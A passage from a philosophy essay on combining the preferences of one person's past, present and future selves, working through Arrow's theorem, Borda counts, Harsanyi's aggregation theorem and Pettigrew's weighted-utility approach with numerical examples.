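A third option is to restrict the principle to cases where the selves agree about which outcomes are more likely as well as which are better. Mongin credits Isaac Levi, among others, with suggesting such a restriction. He shows that the theorem doesn't apply to the restricted principle, which allows rules that aren't dictatorial. But if the combined ranking also has to maximize expected utility, the restricted principle implies that the combined view must treat one event as more likely than another whenever all the selves do, which Mongin thinks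 is false.

His counterexample is an urn in which nine balls in ten are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Anyone who draws a white ball will think there is a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both draw white balls, both think an even total unlikely, although the total is two. Someone who hears both opinions can work out that both balls were white, and should reject the opinions. The example depends on the two people not sharing what they saw, but a person's later self usually remembers what the earlier one learned. The objection therefore has less force within a life, except where the person has forgotten something important.

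For a single person, a simpler reply is that whoever decides at 30 can evaluate every self's utilities using the beliefs they have at 30. With a 10% chance of the station, the 40-year-old's utilities give 1.3 for the flat and 2.1 for the village, so the selves no longer agree. With a 90% chance, they still disagree, but the 30-year-old's utilities favor the village and the 40-year-old's favor the flat. So the selves agreed only because we paired each self's utilities with its own beliefs. When all the selves' utilities use the same probabilities, averaging the overall evaluations gives the same result as averaging the utilities first, so weak Pareto holds. This seems the best way to keep weak Pareto within a life, though other selves then contribute their values and not their opinions about the facts.

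Pettigrew instead averages both beliefs and utilities, and accepts that this can violate weak Pareto. He acknowledges a further problem, which he attributes to Matthias Hild. If we describe the options without mentioning the station, each self's utility for the flat is its expected utility, and the averages favor the flat by 2.9 to 2.4. Mentioning the station reverses the ranking, though nothing about the person has changed. Pettigrew believes he can solve this, but the problem makes it harder to treat the village's higher ranking as a decisive argument against Pareto.

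### Can a past self block unanimity?

Suppose that all of a person's present and future selves agree, for the same reasons, but a past self disagreed, as the 30-year-old in the running example does about travel and the city. If past selves belong to the electorate, the vote isn't unanimous, so Pareto doesn't apply and no longer guarantees travel. An aggregation rule that gives past selves little weight may still choose it.

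Blandine used to want to be in a band but now wants to study physics. Suppose her past self gets a weight of 0.2 and prefers the band by 10 units, while her present and future selves get 0.4 each and prefer physics by 1 unit. The band then wins by 2 to 0.8, so Blandine joins a band even though her present and future selves both prefer physics.

We could require unanimity only among present and future selves. Otherwise, almost any past wish could prevent Pareto from applying. Pettigrew mentions the philosopher R. M. Hare's example of someone who wanted to be a train driver as a young boy. It would be absurd if that wish could block Pareto in his choice of career as an adult. Many past wishes also seem to have been conditional on the person still caring about the same things. If Blandine wanted to play in a band only for as long as she cared about music, that wish doesn't count against her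 studying physics once she has stopped caring.

But the restricted principle becomes more powerful as a person gets older. At 30, all three selves in the running example count, and they disagree about the city and travel. At 50, only two count and travel wins, although no self's preferences have turned out differently than expected. On a deathbed, only one self remains, and its strict preferences are automatically unanimous, so it can overrule any wish the person held throughout their earlier life.

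## Arrow's theorem for one person's changing rankings

Since weak Pareto gives no answer when selves disagree, the person needs a rule that also works for disagreements. Arrow proved that no rule meets five conditions, each of which looks reasonable by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states them in their standard form, which carries over to selves as follows:

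- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule handles every possible profile of the selves' orderings.
- **Social ordering:** the combined ranking is always complete and transitive, though it may contain ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** the combined ranking respects every unanimous strict preference, as before.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if each self ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the combined ranking of x against y is also the same in both.
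- **No dictator:** there is no self whose strict preferences the combined ranking follows in every profile, whatever the other selves prefer.

Arrow's theorem is that no aggregation rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of selves. Fernando's pension form offers only two options, so a majority vote among his selves would satisfy every condition.

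The combined ranking can differ from a dictator's own ranking. Suppose a rule follows the 30-year-old's strict preferences and uses the 50-year-old's preferences only where the 30-year-old is indifferent. The 30-year-old is still a dictator, even though the combined ranking sometimes contains strict preferences that the 30-year-old lacks.

Giving the selves unequal weights doesn't avoid the theorem, because none of its conditions requires equal weights. If three selves have 26, 12 and 12 votes, as they did when votes were assigned by the year, majority rule makes the earliest self a dictator, since it can outvote the other two together. With weights of 20, 15 and 15, no self is a dictator, but any two can outvote the third, so the running example again produces a majority cycle.

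### Why the conditions conflict

A group of selves is decisive if the combined ranking puts one option above another whenever every member of the group strictly prefers it, whatever the other selves prefer. Weak Pareto means that the group of all selves is decisive. A dictator is a decisive group with one member. The proof shows that we can keep shrinking a decisive group to a smaller decisive group until only one self, the dictator, is left.

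The first step is to show that a group of selves is decisive if it prevails against all the other selves on a single pair of options. Suppose that in some profile all the group's members prefer x to y, all the other selves prefer y to x, and the combined ranking puts x above y. Take a third option, z, and consider a profile where the members rank x first, y second and z third. The other selves all rank y above both x and z, but may rank x against z in any way.

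By independence, the combined ranking still puts x above y. Every self prefers y to z, so weak Pareto puts y above z, and transitivity then puts x above z. We assumed nothing about how the other selves rank x against z, so by independence the combined ranking puts x above z whenever every member of the group does.

We can also extend the group's power in the other direction. If the members rank z first, x second and y third, and everyone else ranks both z and y above x, then z must rank above y by the same reasoning. Repeating these two arguments covers every pair of options, so the group is decisive.

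Suppose that the selves at 30 and 50 are decisive together. In the running example, the self at 30 ranks city first, then farm, then travel; the self at 50 ranks farm first, then travel, then city; and the self at 70 ranks travel first, then city, then farm.

The selves at 30 and 50 both prefer the farm to travel, so the combined ranking puts the farm above travel. It must also rank the city against travel, which leaves two possibilities:

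1. It puts the city above travel. Only the 30-year-old prefers this, so by the first step the 30-year-old is decisive alone.
2. It puts travel at least as high as the city. Since the farm is above travel, the farm must also be above the city. Only the 50-year-old prefers this, so the 50-year-old is decisive alone.

Either way, one self is a dictator. The same argument reduces three selves to two. Suppose the selves at 30 and 50 rank the city first, the farm second and travel third, while the 70-year-old ranks the farm first, travel second and the city third. All three prefer the farm to travel. If the combined ranking puts the city above travel, the two younger selves are decisive together. Otherwise it puts the farm above the city, as only the 70-year-old does, which makes the 70-year-old a dictator.

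With more selves, we keep splitting the decisive group until one self remains. The number of selves must be finite because an infinite group could keep shrinking without ever reaching a single self. The proof applies to any rule that meets the first four conditions, even though it uses a profile that causes problems for majority rule.

### Which profiles can occur in one life?

Arrow wanted a rule to handle every profile because we may have to choose the rule before we know what people prefer. With three options and three selves, there are 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles if ties are allowed. Arrow's reason partly applies to a single life, since nobody at 30 knows what they will want at 70. But a person's successive rankings are correlated. Someone who loves farm life at 50 will probably still love it at 51, and it may be impossible for anyone to reverse their whole ranking every year.

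Correlation helps only if it rules out the troublesome profiles rather than just making them unlikely, and versions of the theorem hold even when many profiles are impossible. Sensible, orderly preferences can also produce a cycle. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, gives an example in which an engineer compares four designs of increasing power. For three of them, *a*, *b* and *d*, the rankings are *a*, *b*, *d* by weight, *b*, *d*, *a* by power relative to weight, and *d*, *a*, *b* by cost. Someone who cared only about weight at 30, power relative to weight at 50 and cost at 70 would have the preference pattern in the running example. Some restrictions, such as single-peaked preferences, do prevent cycles, but we would need a reason to expect a person's successive rankings to satisfy them.

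Limiting the profiles can also make the dictator condition too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Zelig, a committee member who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three, Zelig is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator under majority rule even though he only follows others. Similarly, if a person's ranking at 50 always matches their ranking at 30 or at 70, majority rule among these three selves makes the 50-year-old a dictator, but only because the 50-year-old never disagrees with both of the others.

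According to Binder's *Plural identities and preference formation* (2014), the philosopher Susan Hurley raised a different objection in 1985, arguing that Arrow's conditions conflict with the supervenience of evaluative judgments, the principle that two things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way. The objection seems strongest against unrestricted domain. Suppose I want to be both kind and honest, and I'm choosing what to tell a friend. How kind each remark would be depends on the remark and the circumstances, so we can't keep all those facts the same and suppose that the kindest remark is now the cruelest.

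Hurley's objection concerns values that conflict at one time. Tastes at different times can vary more freely, since someone can love a farm at 50 and be bored by the same farm at 70. Her objection applies to successive selves only if each self is judging which life is really better, rather than expressing a taste.

Another reason Binder gives for starting with an unrestricted domain is that the procedure should work for different people. One person's tastes may only ever change slowly, but a general account of how to combine selves also has to cover people whose tastes change quickly.

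### What if only the actual profile matters?

A more radical reply is that a person has only one actual profile. The economist Ian Little objected to Arrow in 1952 that when tastes change we have "a new world and a new order", and the new order needn't bear any particular relation to the old one. If he is right, the person needs a combined ranking only for their actual selves, and independence doesn't constrain it because that condition compares different profiles.

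In 1976, Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single profile. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires the combined ranking to treat x and y the same way as z and w if the selves divide over both pairs in the same way. Neutrality has no effect on the running example, because the selves divide differently over each pair. So these theorems need a profile with more variety than the example has.

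Neutrality is hard to accept within a life. Suppose two selves each want as much money as possible for their own years, and there are four ways to divide it:

| Plan | Share for youth | Share for old age |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 90% |
| D | 0% | 100% |

The older self prefers saving a tenth of the person's money to saving nothing, and also prefers that the younger self give up the last tenth of what they live on rather than keep it. The younger self has the opposite preference in each case. Neutrality requires both choices to be settled the same way, so if the person should save the first tenth, they should also give up the last. The economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed neutrality with a similar example about redistributing chocolate.

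The conclusion is also weaker when there is only one profile, because a dictator is then only a self whose strict preferences all match the combined ranking. Aanund Hylland pointed out that such a dictator may have been on the winning side of every issue in a fair procedure. The single-profile theorems therefore give us little reason to worry unless we already think that only the pattern of the selves' rankings matters.

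### A ranking or only a choice?

Arrow required the combined ranking to be complete and transitive so that collective choices would be rational. The economist James Buchanan criticized him for expecting rationality, a property of individuals, from a group. That criticism is much weaker when the group consists of one person's successive selves, because together they are an individual.

Still, perhaps the person needs only a choice. Someone who picks once from three lives has to find the best one and can ignore the order of the other two. But people usually narrow down their options in stages, and without transitivity the result can depend on how they do it. Charles Plott developed this argument, which Arrow had only mentioned. Suppose the person in the running example uses majority rule:

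- If they first compare the city with the farm and the farm with travel, the city and the farm survive. The city then beats the farm.
- If they first compare the city with travel and the farm with travel, travel and the farm survive. The farm then beats travel.

The person ends up in the city or on the farm depending only on which comparisons came first.

Plott found that this problem can be avoided if strict preferences are transitive, even if ties are not. Allan Gibbard showed that every rule that meets this weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions, leaving aside the ban on dictators, gives power to an oligarchy, which is a dictatorship if it has only one member. The combined ranking follows the oligarchs whenever they all strictly prefer one option to another, and it never reverses a strict preference held by any of them.

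Suppose the selves at 30 and 50 are the oligarchs. The farm then ranks above travel, but the city ties with both because the two oligarchs disagree about where it ranks. The person can choose the city or the farm, and the 70-year-old's preference for travel has no effect. If all three selves are oligarchs, all three options tie. Giving more selves a veto is fairer, but the rule then gives less guidance.

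Steedman and Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a decision-taker with several souls at once, and Krause later developed a way for such a person to choose. As Vienneau describes it, Krause uses "character" to mean an agent's method of choosing based on several rankings. Different agents can have different characters, and an agent's rankings can change with experience. This is helpful because it lets the aggregation rule vary from person to person. But successive selves can also disagree about the rule. Someone might think at 30 that the majority of their selves should prevail, and at 70 that the last years deserve more weight, so we would still need to know which self's character to use.

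### Selves with no opinion

The voting model assumes that each self can compare every pair of lives, but real selves often can't. A 30-year-old may have no view about which kind of nursing home would be best, and a 70-year-old may no longer care which university they attended. These gaps might seem to make aggregation easier, since selves without opinions have less to disagree about.

Binder models parts of a person's identity that rank only some pairs of options, and assumes that any such ranking could occur. Suppose we require that if one part prefers x to y and no other part can compare them, the combined preference also favors x. Binder proves that even this seemingly modest requirement leads to cycles whenever there are at least two parts and four options.

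The proof uses only the rankings, so it works equally well for a person's successive selves. Suppose a person could be an actor or a teacher, in the city or in a village. At 30 they have opinions only about which job suits each place, and would rather act in the city but teach in a village. At 70 they have opinions only about which place suits each job, and would rather live in the city if they teach but in a village if they act.

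| Comparison | Whose preference |
|---|---|
| City actor over city teacher | The self at 30 |
| City teacher over village teacher | The self at 70 |
| Village teacher over village actor | The self at 30 |
| Village actor over city actor | The self at 70 |

Neither self opposes any of these preferences or has preferences that form a cycle. But their combined preferences do form a cycle, so every option is worse than some other option.

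A weaker demand leads to something more like Arrow's result. For each pair of options, suppose at least one part of the person can settle the matter when all the others are silent. Binder adds three conditions:

1. Any profile of incomplete rankings can occur.
2. The combined preference is transitive.
3. A combined preference for x over y survives if everyone who preferred x still does and nobody who was silent comes to prefer y.

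With at least three options, one part of the person then determines the person's whole ranking, including which options are left unranked against each other. If that part can't compare two options, neither can the person, even when every other part agrees on how to rank them.

Binder avoids the problem by restricting which rankings can occur together. Whenever some part prefers x to y and some part prefers y to z, at least one part must prefer x to z. We can then rank one option above another, without creating a cycle, if at least one part prefers it and none prefers the other. This looser Pareto principle produced a cycle earlier, when selves couldn't compare most of the options.

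The actor's case violates the restriction because neither self has a view on how being a city actor compares with being a village teacher. Someone with several identities at one time can notice this gap and think about the comparison. This is harder for successive selves, since the 30-year-old can form an opinion but can't ask the 70-year-old to do the same. Even when the restriction holds, the rule doesn't rank options on which the selves disagree, so it ranks nothing in the running example.

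### Borda counts and the case against independence

A self who is a dictator prevails in every profile, including ones in which that self's preferences are foolish. It could be sensible to follow whichever self has the best judgment, but people who want to do so may not need to reject the condition that no self is a dictator, since a rule that followed different selves in different profiles might have no dictator. By Arrow's theorem, such a rule would have to violate independence if it met the other conditions.

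Independence may be the easiest condition to give up. Pettigrew rejects it by appealing to the Borda count, which scores options by their position in each self's ranking. With five options, a self's favorite gets 5 points, the next gets 4, and so on down to 1. We then rank the options by their average scores.

Pettigrew's "Careers" example has two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben. Each has a current self and two possible future selves, only one of which will come to exist.

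| Self | 5 points | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann now | Police officer | Librarian | Carpenter | Actor | Ranger |
| Ann later, first possibility | Librarian | Police officer | Actor | Carpenter | Ranger |
| Ann later, second possibility | Librarian | Ranger | Police officer | Carpenter | Actor |
| Ben now | Police officer | Carpenter | Ranger | Actor | Librarian |
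| Ben later, first possibility | Librarian | Actor | Police officer | Carpenter | Ranger |
| Ben later, second possibility | Actor | Carpenter | Ranger | Librarian | Police officer |

Ann and Ben both currently prefer being police officers to being librarians, and all their possible future selves prefer being librarians. Independence therefore requires Ann's combined ranking and Ben's to order these two careers the same way.

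To calculate Borda scores, Pettigrew averages the current self with each possible future self and gives both possibilities a 50% chance:

- Ann, police officer: 0.5 × (5 + 4)/2 + 0.5 × (5 + 3)/2 = 4.25
- Ann, librarian: 0.5 × (4 + 5)/2 + 0.5 × (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5
- Ben, police officer: 0.5 × (5 + 3)/2 + 0.5 × (5 + 1)/2 = 3.5
- Ben, librarian: 0.5 × (1 + 5)/2 + 0.5 × (1 + 2)/2 = 2.25

So Ann should prefer to be a librarian, while Ben should prefer to be a police officer, though that ties with carpenter for first place at 3.5. The difference comes mostly from their current selves. Ann currently ranks librarian just below police officer, while Ben ranks it last, with three careers in between. Pettigrew takes this as rough evidence that Ben's current preference is stronger. Under Independence, we can't use that evidence, even though it seems relevant to which career is better for each of them.

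Others have defended violating independence. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls imposing it on ethical methods of aggregation "an unfortunate idea" and attributes it to logical positivism's influence on economics. *Aggregating extended preferences* reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point, recommending rules that violate independence as a way to compare different people's well-being. Using Borda within one person also has a precedent. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, discusses William MacAskill's proposal that someone unsure which moral theory is right should combine the theories with a kind of weighted Borda count.

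Arrow's arguments for independence don't seem conclusive. One was that we can't observe people's preferences among options that aren't available. But all five careers are available to Ann and Ben, and nobody can yet observe a future self's preferences about any of them. Another familiar argument is that voters can exploit the Borda count by misreporting their rankings. Pettigrew replies that we are combining the selves' true rankings, not their ballots.

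I think the most serious objection is that the Borda count gives too much influence to options nobody should choose.

In the running example, all three lives tie with 6 points each. If we add a second farm, identical except for a leaky roof, and every self ranks it immediately below the first, there are four options. The farm then wins with 9 points, while the city gets 8, travel 7 and the leaky farm 6. If we instead add a slightly worse version of the city life, the city wins with 9 points, while travel gets 8 and the farm 7. No self has changed how it ranks the original three lives, and the added option gets the fewest points in both cases.

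This is close to Arrow's example of a candidate who dies after the vote, which he used to argue that preferences about unavailable candidates shouldn't affect the choice among the rest. His example changes the list of options, while independence concerns changes in the selves' preferences over a fixed list. But either kind of change can reverse the Borda count's ranking of two lives. Suppose the list always contains a fourth life, which the selves rank just below the farm in one profile and just below the city in another. The farm beats the city in the first profile and loses to it in the second, although no self changes its ranking of the two.

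A defender could insist on a list of genuinely different lives. That would exclude the leaky farm, but it requires a way to decide when two lives are different enough, much as counting selves required a way to tell when one self ends and another begins. There is no official list of possible lives, so people could change the result unintentionally by describing their options in one area in more detail.

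Pettigrew doesn't recommend the Borda count either, because an option's position in a ranking is only a rough guide to how strongly someone prefers it. Ann might currently want very much to be a police officer and care little about the other four careers, while Ben likes all five almost equally. The Borda count would still treat Ben's preference for police officer over librarian as four times as strong as Ann's. Pettigrew thinks the count may be useful when we have only rankings, but that when we know how strong the selves' preferences are, we should use those strengths directly.

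## Averaging utilities instead of combining rankings

To use the strengths of the selves' preferences directly, we can average their utilities. For selves with utility functions U₁ to Uₙ, and weights w₁ to wₙ that are never negative and sum to 1, the combined utility of a life x is:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Suppose someone prefers a city career at 30 and a farm at 70. The table gives two versions of the older self and weights both selves equally.

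| Older self's preference | City at 30 | Farm at 30 | City at 70 | Farm at 70 | City average | Farm average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Strong | 10 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 6.5 |

As with Pettigrew's two groups of voters, the averages favor different options although the rankings are the same.

Averaging therefore violates Arrow's independence condition, but it satisfies a version for utilities, in which the combined ranking of x and y depends only on the selves' utilities for x and y. So adding a leaky farm to the list can't reverse the order of the other lives, as it could under the Borda count. Averaging also ranks the options completely and transitively and satisfies weak Pareto. If at least two selves have positive weight and there is no limit on how strong a preference can be, no self is a dictator.

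Averaging avoids Arrow's theorem only if the selves' utilities share a scale. If they don't, a gap of 6 between the city and the farm could equally be written as 3 or 600, so we can learn from the two numbers only which life the self prefers. The utility version of independence then reduces to Arrow's version, and Arrow's theorem applies again. Sen proved this in 1970.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities rather than combining them in some other way. His aggregation theorem, which d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, trace to a 1955 article, has three premises:

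1. Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The combined preferences over lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
3. The combined preferences satisfy Pareto indifference for lotteries.

It follows that the combined utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant. These premises allow zero or negative weights, but if we replace the third premise with strong Pareto, every weight must be positive, as in Suzuki's version in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem*.

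When the individuals are selves, the first premise requires each self to rank gambles between lives, such as a coin toss between the city and the farm. The theorem assumes that all the selves use the same probabilities, so it doesn't cover selves who disagree about the facts. The second premise, as before, is easier to accept for a person than for a society. The third extends Pareto indifference from lives to gambles between them.

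Suppose life A gives the younger self a utility of 10 and the older self 0, life B gives them 0 and 10, and life C gives both 5. A coin toss between A and B gives each self an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and C. The third premise implies that the person is indifferent too. The second premise then implies that the combined utility of C is exactly halfway between those of A and B. Applying this reasoning to other gambles rules out every formula except a weighted sum.

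One could object that C is better than the toss because the toss is certain to leave one self with nothing. This is a familiar objection about fairness between people, but within one life it is only as strong as the case for treating selves like separate people. If selves are not like separate people, A and B are just lives with one good half and one bad half.

The result holds approximately when the Pareto conditions are only approximately satisfied. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a combined utility function violates them by no more than a certain amount, it differs from some weighted sum by at most half that amount.

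A more serious problem is that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorems represent preferences over gambles, which needn't match how good each life would be for a self. A person who becomes more cautious with age can have different utilities even though they would enjoy every life as much as before. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen criticized the theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics.

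### Pettigrew's solution

Pettigrew reaches a similar formula by a different route, which he calls the Aggregate Utility Solution. The present self makes the decision on behalf of a collective of past, present and possible future selves. It considers each way the world might turn out, including what its later selves would value. For each of these states, it averages the utilities of the selves who exist in that state. It then weights each average by the probability of the state and chooses the option with the highest total. In symbols, the value of an option a is:

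V(a) = Σ P(s if a) × [w₁U₁(a, s) + … + wₙUₙ(a, s)]

The sum runs over all the states s, and the selves, their utilities and their weights can vary from state to state.

Pettigrew argues that groups in general should average beliefs and utilities separately, but for one person's selves averages only the utilities and takes the probabilities from the present self. If that self is rational, its beliefs already take account of what it knows about its past and future beliefs. All the selves also want their beliefs to be accurate, so none can complain if the decision relies on the present self's best attempt at accuracy. But they could complain if the present self consulted only its own values.

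This doesn't remove Hild's problem, that describing the options in more detail can reverse their ranking. In the station example, the village wins by 2 to 1.7 if we use the 30-year-old's beliefs throughout, but the flat still wins if we don't mention the station. Pettigrew's answer is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Adding more detail then changes no self's utilities. This gives a principled stopping point, but it is hard for a 30-year-old to follow, because they may not yet have heard of some things they will care about at 70.

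### Finding a common scale

We can measure a single self's utilities using gambles. We assign any two numbers to the self's worst and best outcomes, say 0 and 1. If the self is indifferent between the farm and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the farm gets 0.7. Pettigrew treats this as a fallible way to measure how strong a desire is, as a thermometer is for temperature.

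Pettigrew objects to giving every self a utility of 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. On that scale, someone who imagines a form of torture worse than any they had thought of before raises their utility for lemon ice cream, and he thinks that imagining worse things can't make ice cream more valuable.

Harsanyi proposed comparing people by empathy. We would ask whether we'd rather be Ben in one situation or Camille in another, and use our preferences between gambles over such pairs to put both people on one scale. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that these preferences make more sense than critics have supposed, but don't offer a promising way to compare people for theories that equate well-being with satisfied preferences. Pettigrew notes that empathy with one's own later self is likely to fail in the hardest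 cases, such as imagining what one would value as a parent.

If some of a person's values stay the same, they can fix the unit of her utility scale but not its zero point. Aneri, who is choosing between the police and conservation work, might like chocolate ice cream exactly as much after joining the police. But eating it would then mean eating it as a police officer, and she would value being a police officer more than she does now. Only the amount that chocolate adds to her life compared with vanilla would stay the same.

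If the same selves exist whatever we choose, it is enough to be able to compare the gaps between utilities across selves, because moving one self's zero point changes every option's average equally. This isn't enough for Aneri, because her choice affects which later self will exist. She gives police work a utility of 3 now and would give it 10 as an officer. She gives conservation work 5 now and would still give it 5 later if she chose it. With equal weights, police work wins by 6.5 to 5. If we subtract 6 from all the future officer's utilities, the gaps between them don't change, but police work now averages 3.5 and loses.

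Pettigrew therefore compares changes in utility over time with gaps in utility at one time. Suppose someone at 30 gives the city a utility of 9, the farm 6 and travel 1. At 70, they judge that the city's appeal has fallen by the old gap between the city and the farm, which was 3, so the city now gets 6. They also judge that the farm's appeal has fallen by the old gap between the farm and travel, which was 5, so the farm now gets 1. These two values fix the unit and the zero of the utility scale at 70. If the person is now indifferent between the city for certain and an even chance of travel or the farm, travel must get 11.

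People may be able to make such judgments about recent changes, since they remember what they wanted and still share most of the earlier self's character. We could link distant selves through a chain of these comparisons, from 30 to 31, from 31 to 32, and so on. But small errors would compound, so if each step overstated the later self's unit by 1%, the 70-year-old's preferences would look about 49% too strong. Fernando also has to decide at 30, so he would need to predict these judgments rather than make them from memory.

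The method is least reliable when someone's values change deeply and suddenly. Suppose a banker becomes a monk at 50 and says that money and good food now matter little to him compared with prayer. He may care about prayer as much as he once cared about banking and have lost interest in food. Or he may still like food as much as before and care about prayer far more than he ever cared about anything. Both descriptions fit all his current preferences between gambles, but if the second is true, those preferences could outweigh those of every earlier self.

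Pettigrew says that stronger desires also cause stronger hope and disappointment, so these feelings give us some further evidence of how strong a desire is. If the monk doesn't mind missing dinner, the first description seems more likely. But monastic life may have taught him to bear disappointment calmly without making him care less. In such cases, there may be no common scale.

### Why take a weighted average?

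Even with a common scale, we could combine utilities in ways other than averaging. Pettigrew argues for weighted averages from a "principle of minimal mutilation", which says that the combined utilities should be no further from the selves' own utilities than necessary. He proposes five conditions for measuring this distance. One is that two selves get no further apart when they consider a new option and assign it the same utility. Together the conditions imply that we should measure distance as we do between points on a map, or in a way that orders distances identically. So for any combined utilities that aren't a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self.

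For example, a cautious rule might give each life the lower of the selves' two utilities. When the older self's preference is mild, as in the first row of the table, this gives the city 3 and the farm 4. These combined utilities lie 7 from the younger self's and 2 from the older self's. An average that gives the older self three-quarters of the weight assigns 4.75 to the city and 5.5 to the farm, which reduces the distances to about 5.5 and 1.8. Minimal mutilation therefore rules out the cautious rule. This average also favors the farm, but an equal average favors the city. Minimal mutilation doesn't determine which average to use, because moving from one to the other brings the combined utilities closer to one self's and further from the other's.

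Pettigrew also points out that expected utility is itself a weighted average. For each way the world might be, we can imagine a counterpart of ourselves who knows it is that way. Our expected utility for an option is the average of these counterparts' evaluations, weighted by how likely we think each is to be right. The analogy with successive selves is imperfect because the counterparts disagree only about facts and we can use evidence to weight them, whereas we have no such evidence for how much weight to give the 70-year-old's values.

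### The argument moves to the weights

The city wins in the first row of the table if the younger self has more than a third of the weight, and in the second row if the younger self has more than 60%. Harsanyi's theorem allows any positive weights, so it permits either choice in both cases. If the person already had a coherent combined ranking that satisfied Pareto, we could work out the weights from it, but the selves need the weights to find that ranking.

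Disagreements about scale have the same effect. If we double the older self's unit in the first row, the younger self needs half of the total weight, rather than a third, for the city to win. Doubling the older self's weight relative to the younger one's, without changing the unit, would give the same result.

The weights may also vary from one profile to another. D'Aspremont and Mongin note that the theorem is usually presented as a result about a single profile, so it doesn't require the weights to stay the same when the selves' preferences differ. Mongin (1994) proves an analogue that covers many profiles, and argues that it helps answer at least one of Sen's major objections. Pettigrew's argument also lets the weights depend on the utilities, but if they do, even the utility version of independence can fail.

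Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects mainly to this freedom. Pettigrew wants a theory that people can use to make decisions, but under his theory, whether Fernando should sign depends on weights that rationality barely constrains. Pettigrew accepts that rationality sets few absolute constraints, but replies that some weights are still more reasonable than others. He thinks Fernando can reasonably give more weight to his current self because he is more closely connected to it psychologically.

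Burri responds with the example of Fernanda, who now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but expects to prefer charity when she retires. In this case, Pettigrew's reasoning favors the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better, and notes that the theory can easily allow for this too. She concludes that the theory works mainly as a check on decisions people have made in other ways, though she doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

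In a 2021 review, David Strohmaier complains that Pettigrew gives only three pages to higher-order utilities, the values people place on having certain values. Pettigrew's Giang, for example, values seriousness but wishes he valued it a little less. Pettigrew agrees that such wishes matter in Giang's case and says his own solution incorporates them. They might also give Giang a reason to listen to a more frivolous later self. But Fernando may not want to become the man he expects to be at 70, and that man may be glad to have changed.

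The selves could try to settle the weights by averaging their proposals. Suppose the 30-year-old proposes 80% for themselves and 20% for the 70-year-old, while the 70-year-old proposes the reverse. An equal average gives each self 50%, but only because we have already given the two proposals equal weight.

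## Rule by one self: the present, the first or the last

Giving all the weight to one self would end the argument about weights, and the selves would no longer need a common scale. The person could follow whichever self is choosing at the time, always follow the earliest self, or always follow the final one. In the running example, where the rankings are city, farm, travel at 30, farm, travel, city at 50, and travel, city, farm at 70, the three rules favor these lives:

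| Rule | At 30 | At 50 | At 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the present self | City | Farm | Travel |
| Follow the first self | City | City | City |
| Follow the final self | Travel | Travel | Travel |

The first-self and final-self rules each have a dictator in Arrow's sense, because the same self prevails at every date. Under present-self rule, the 30-year-old is the dictator at 30 and the 50-year-old at 50, so no self dictates for the whole life. At any one date, the rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. But those conditions concern a single combined ranking, so they don't require the ranking used at 50 to be consistent with the one used at 30.

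So the person's successive choices can undo one another. Suppose the three options are now ways of spending the years after 50, and the selves rank them as before. At 30, the person can buy cheap land, which would commit them to farming. If they don't, they won't be able to afford land at 50 and will have to choose between the city and travel. At 30 they want the city, so they don't buy. At 50 they prefer travel to the city, so they travel, even though the selves at 30 and 50 both prefer the farm to travel.

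Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives an everyday case with a similar structure. At 1:00 his first choice is to spend five minutes on social media, his second is to stay off it, and his last is to spend thirty minutes there. Once he logs on, thirty minutes will become his first choice. If he acts on his preferences at each moment, he will spend the thirty minutes, which is the outcome he ranks last both beforehand and afterwards.

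People can avoid this by predicting their later choices and treating them as fixed, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. Pettigrew would then stay off social media, and the 30-year-old would buy the land. But neither would get what they most wanted when they first chose.

### The case for the present self

Only the present self can act, and under standard decision theory, people should do what they most prefer at the time they choose. Mitrouchev and Buonomo connect this "present rule" with consumer sovereignty, the principle in economics that people are the best judges of their own well-being. This approach lets economists leave people free to change their minds without deciding which of their preferences is correct.

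Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, defends a more general view on which rationality concerns a person at a time, not over their whole life. His first principle, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes people ought to have at one time don't directly depend on the attitudes they have at other times. His second, Impartiality, is that when people work out what attitudes to have, their beliefs about their own past and future attitudes should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

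Hedden imagines a physicist, Frank, who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence. Frank seems irrational, whereas a conference of physicists who disagree may not. This suggests that people must be consistent with themselves in a way they needn't be with others. Hedden replies that the physicists may disagree only because their evidence differs, while Frank has the same evidence all day.

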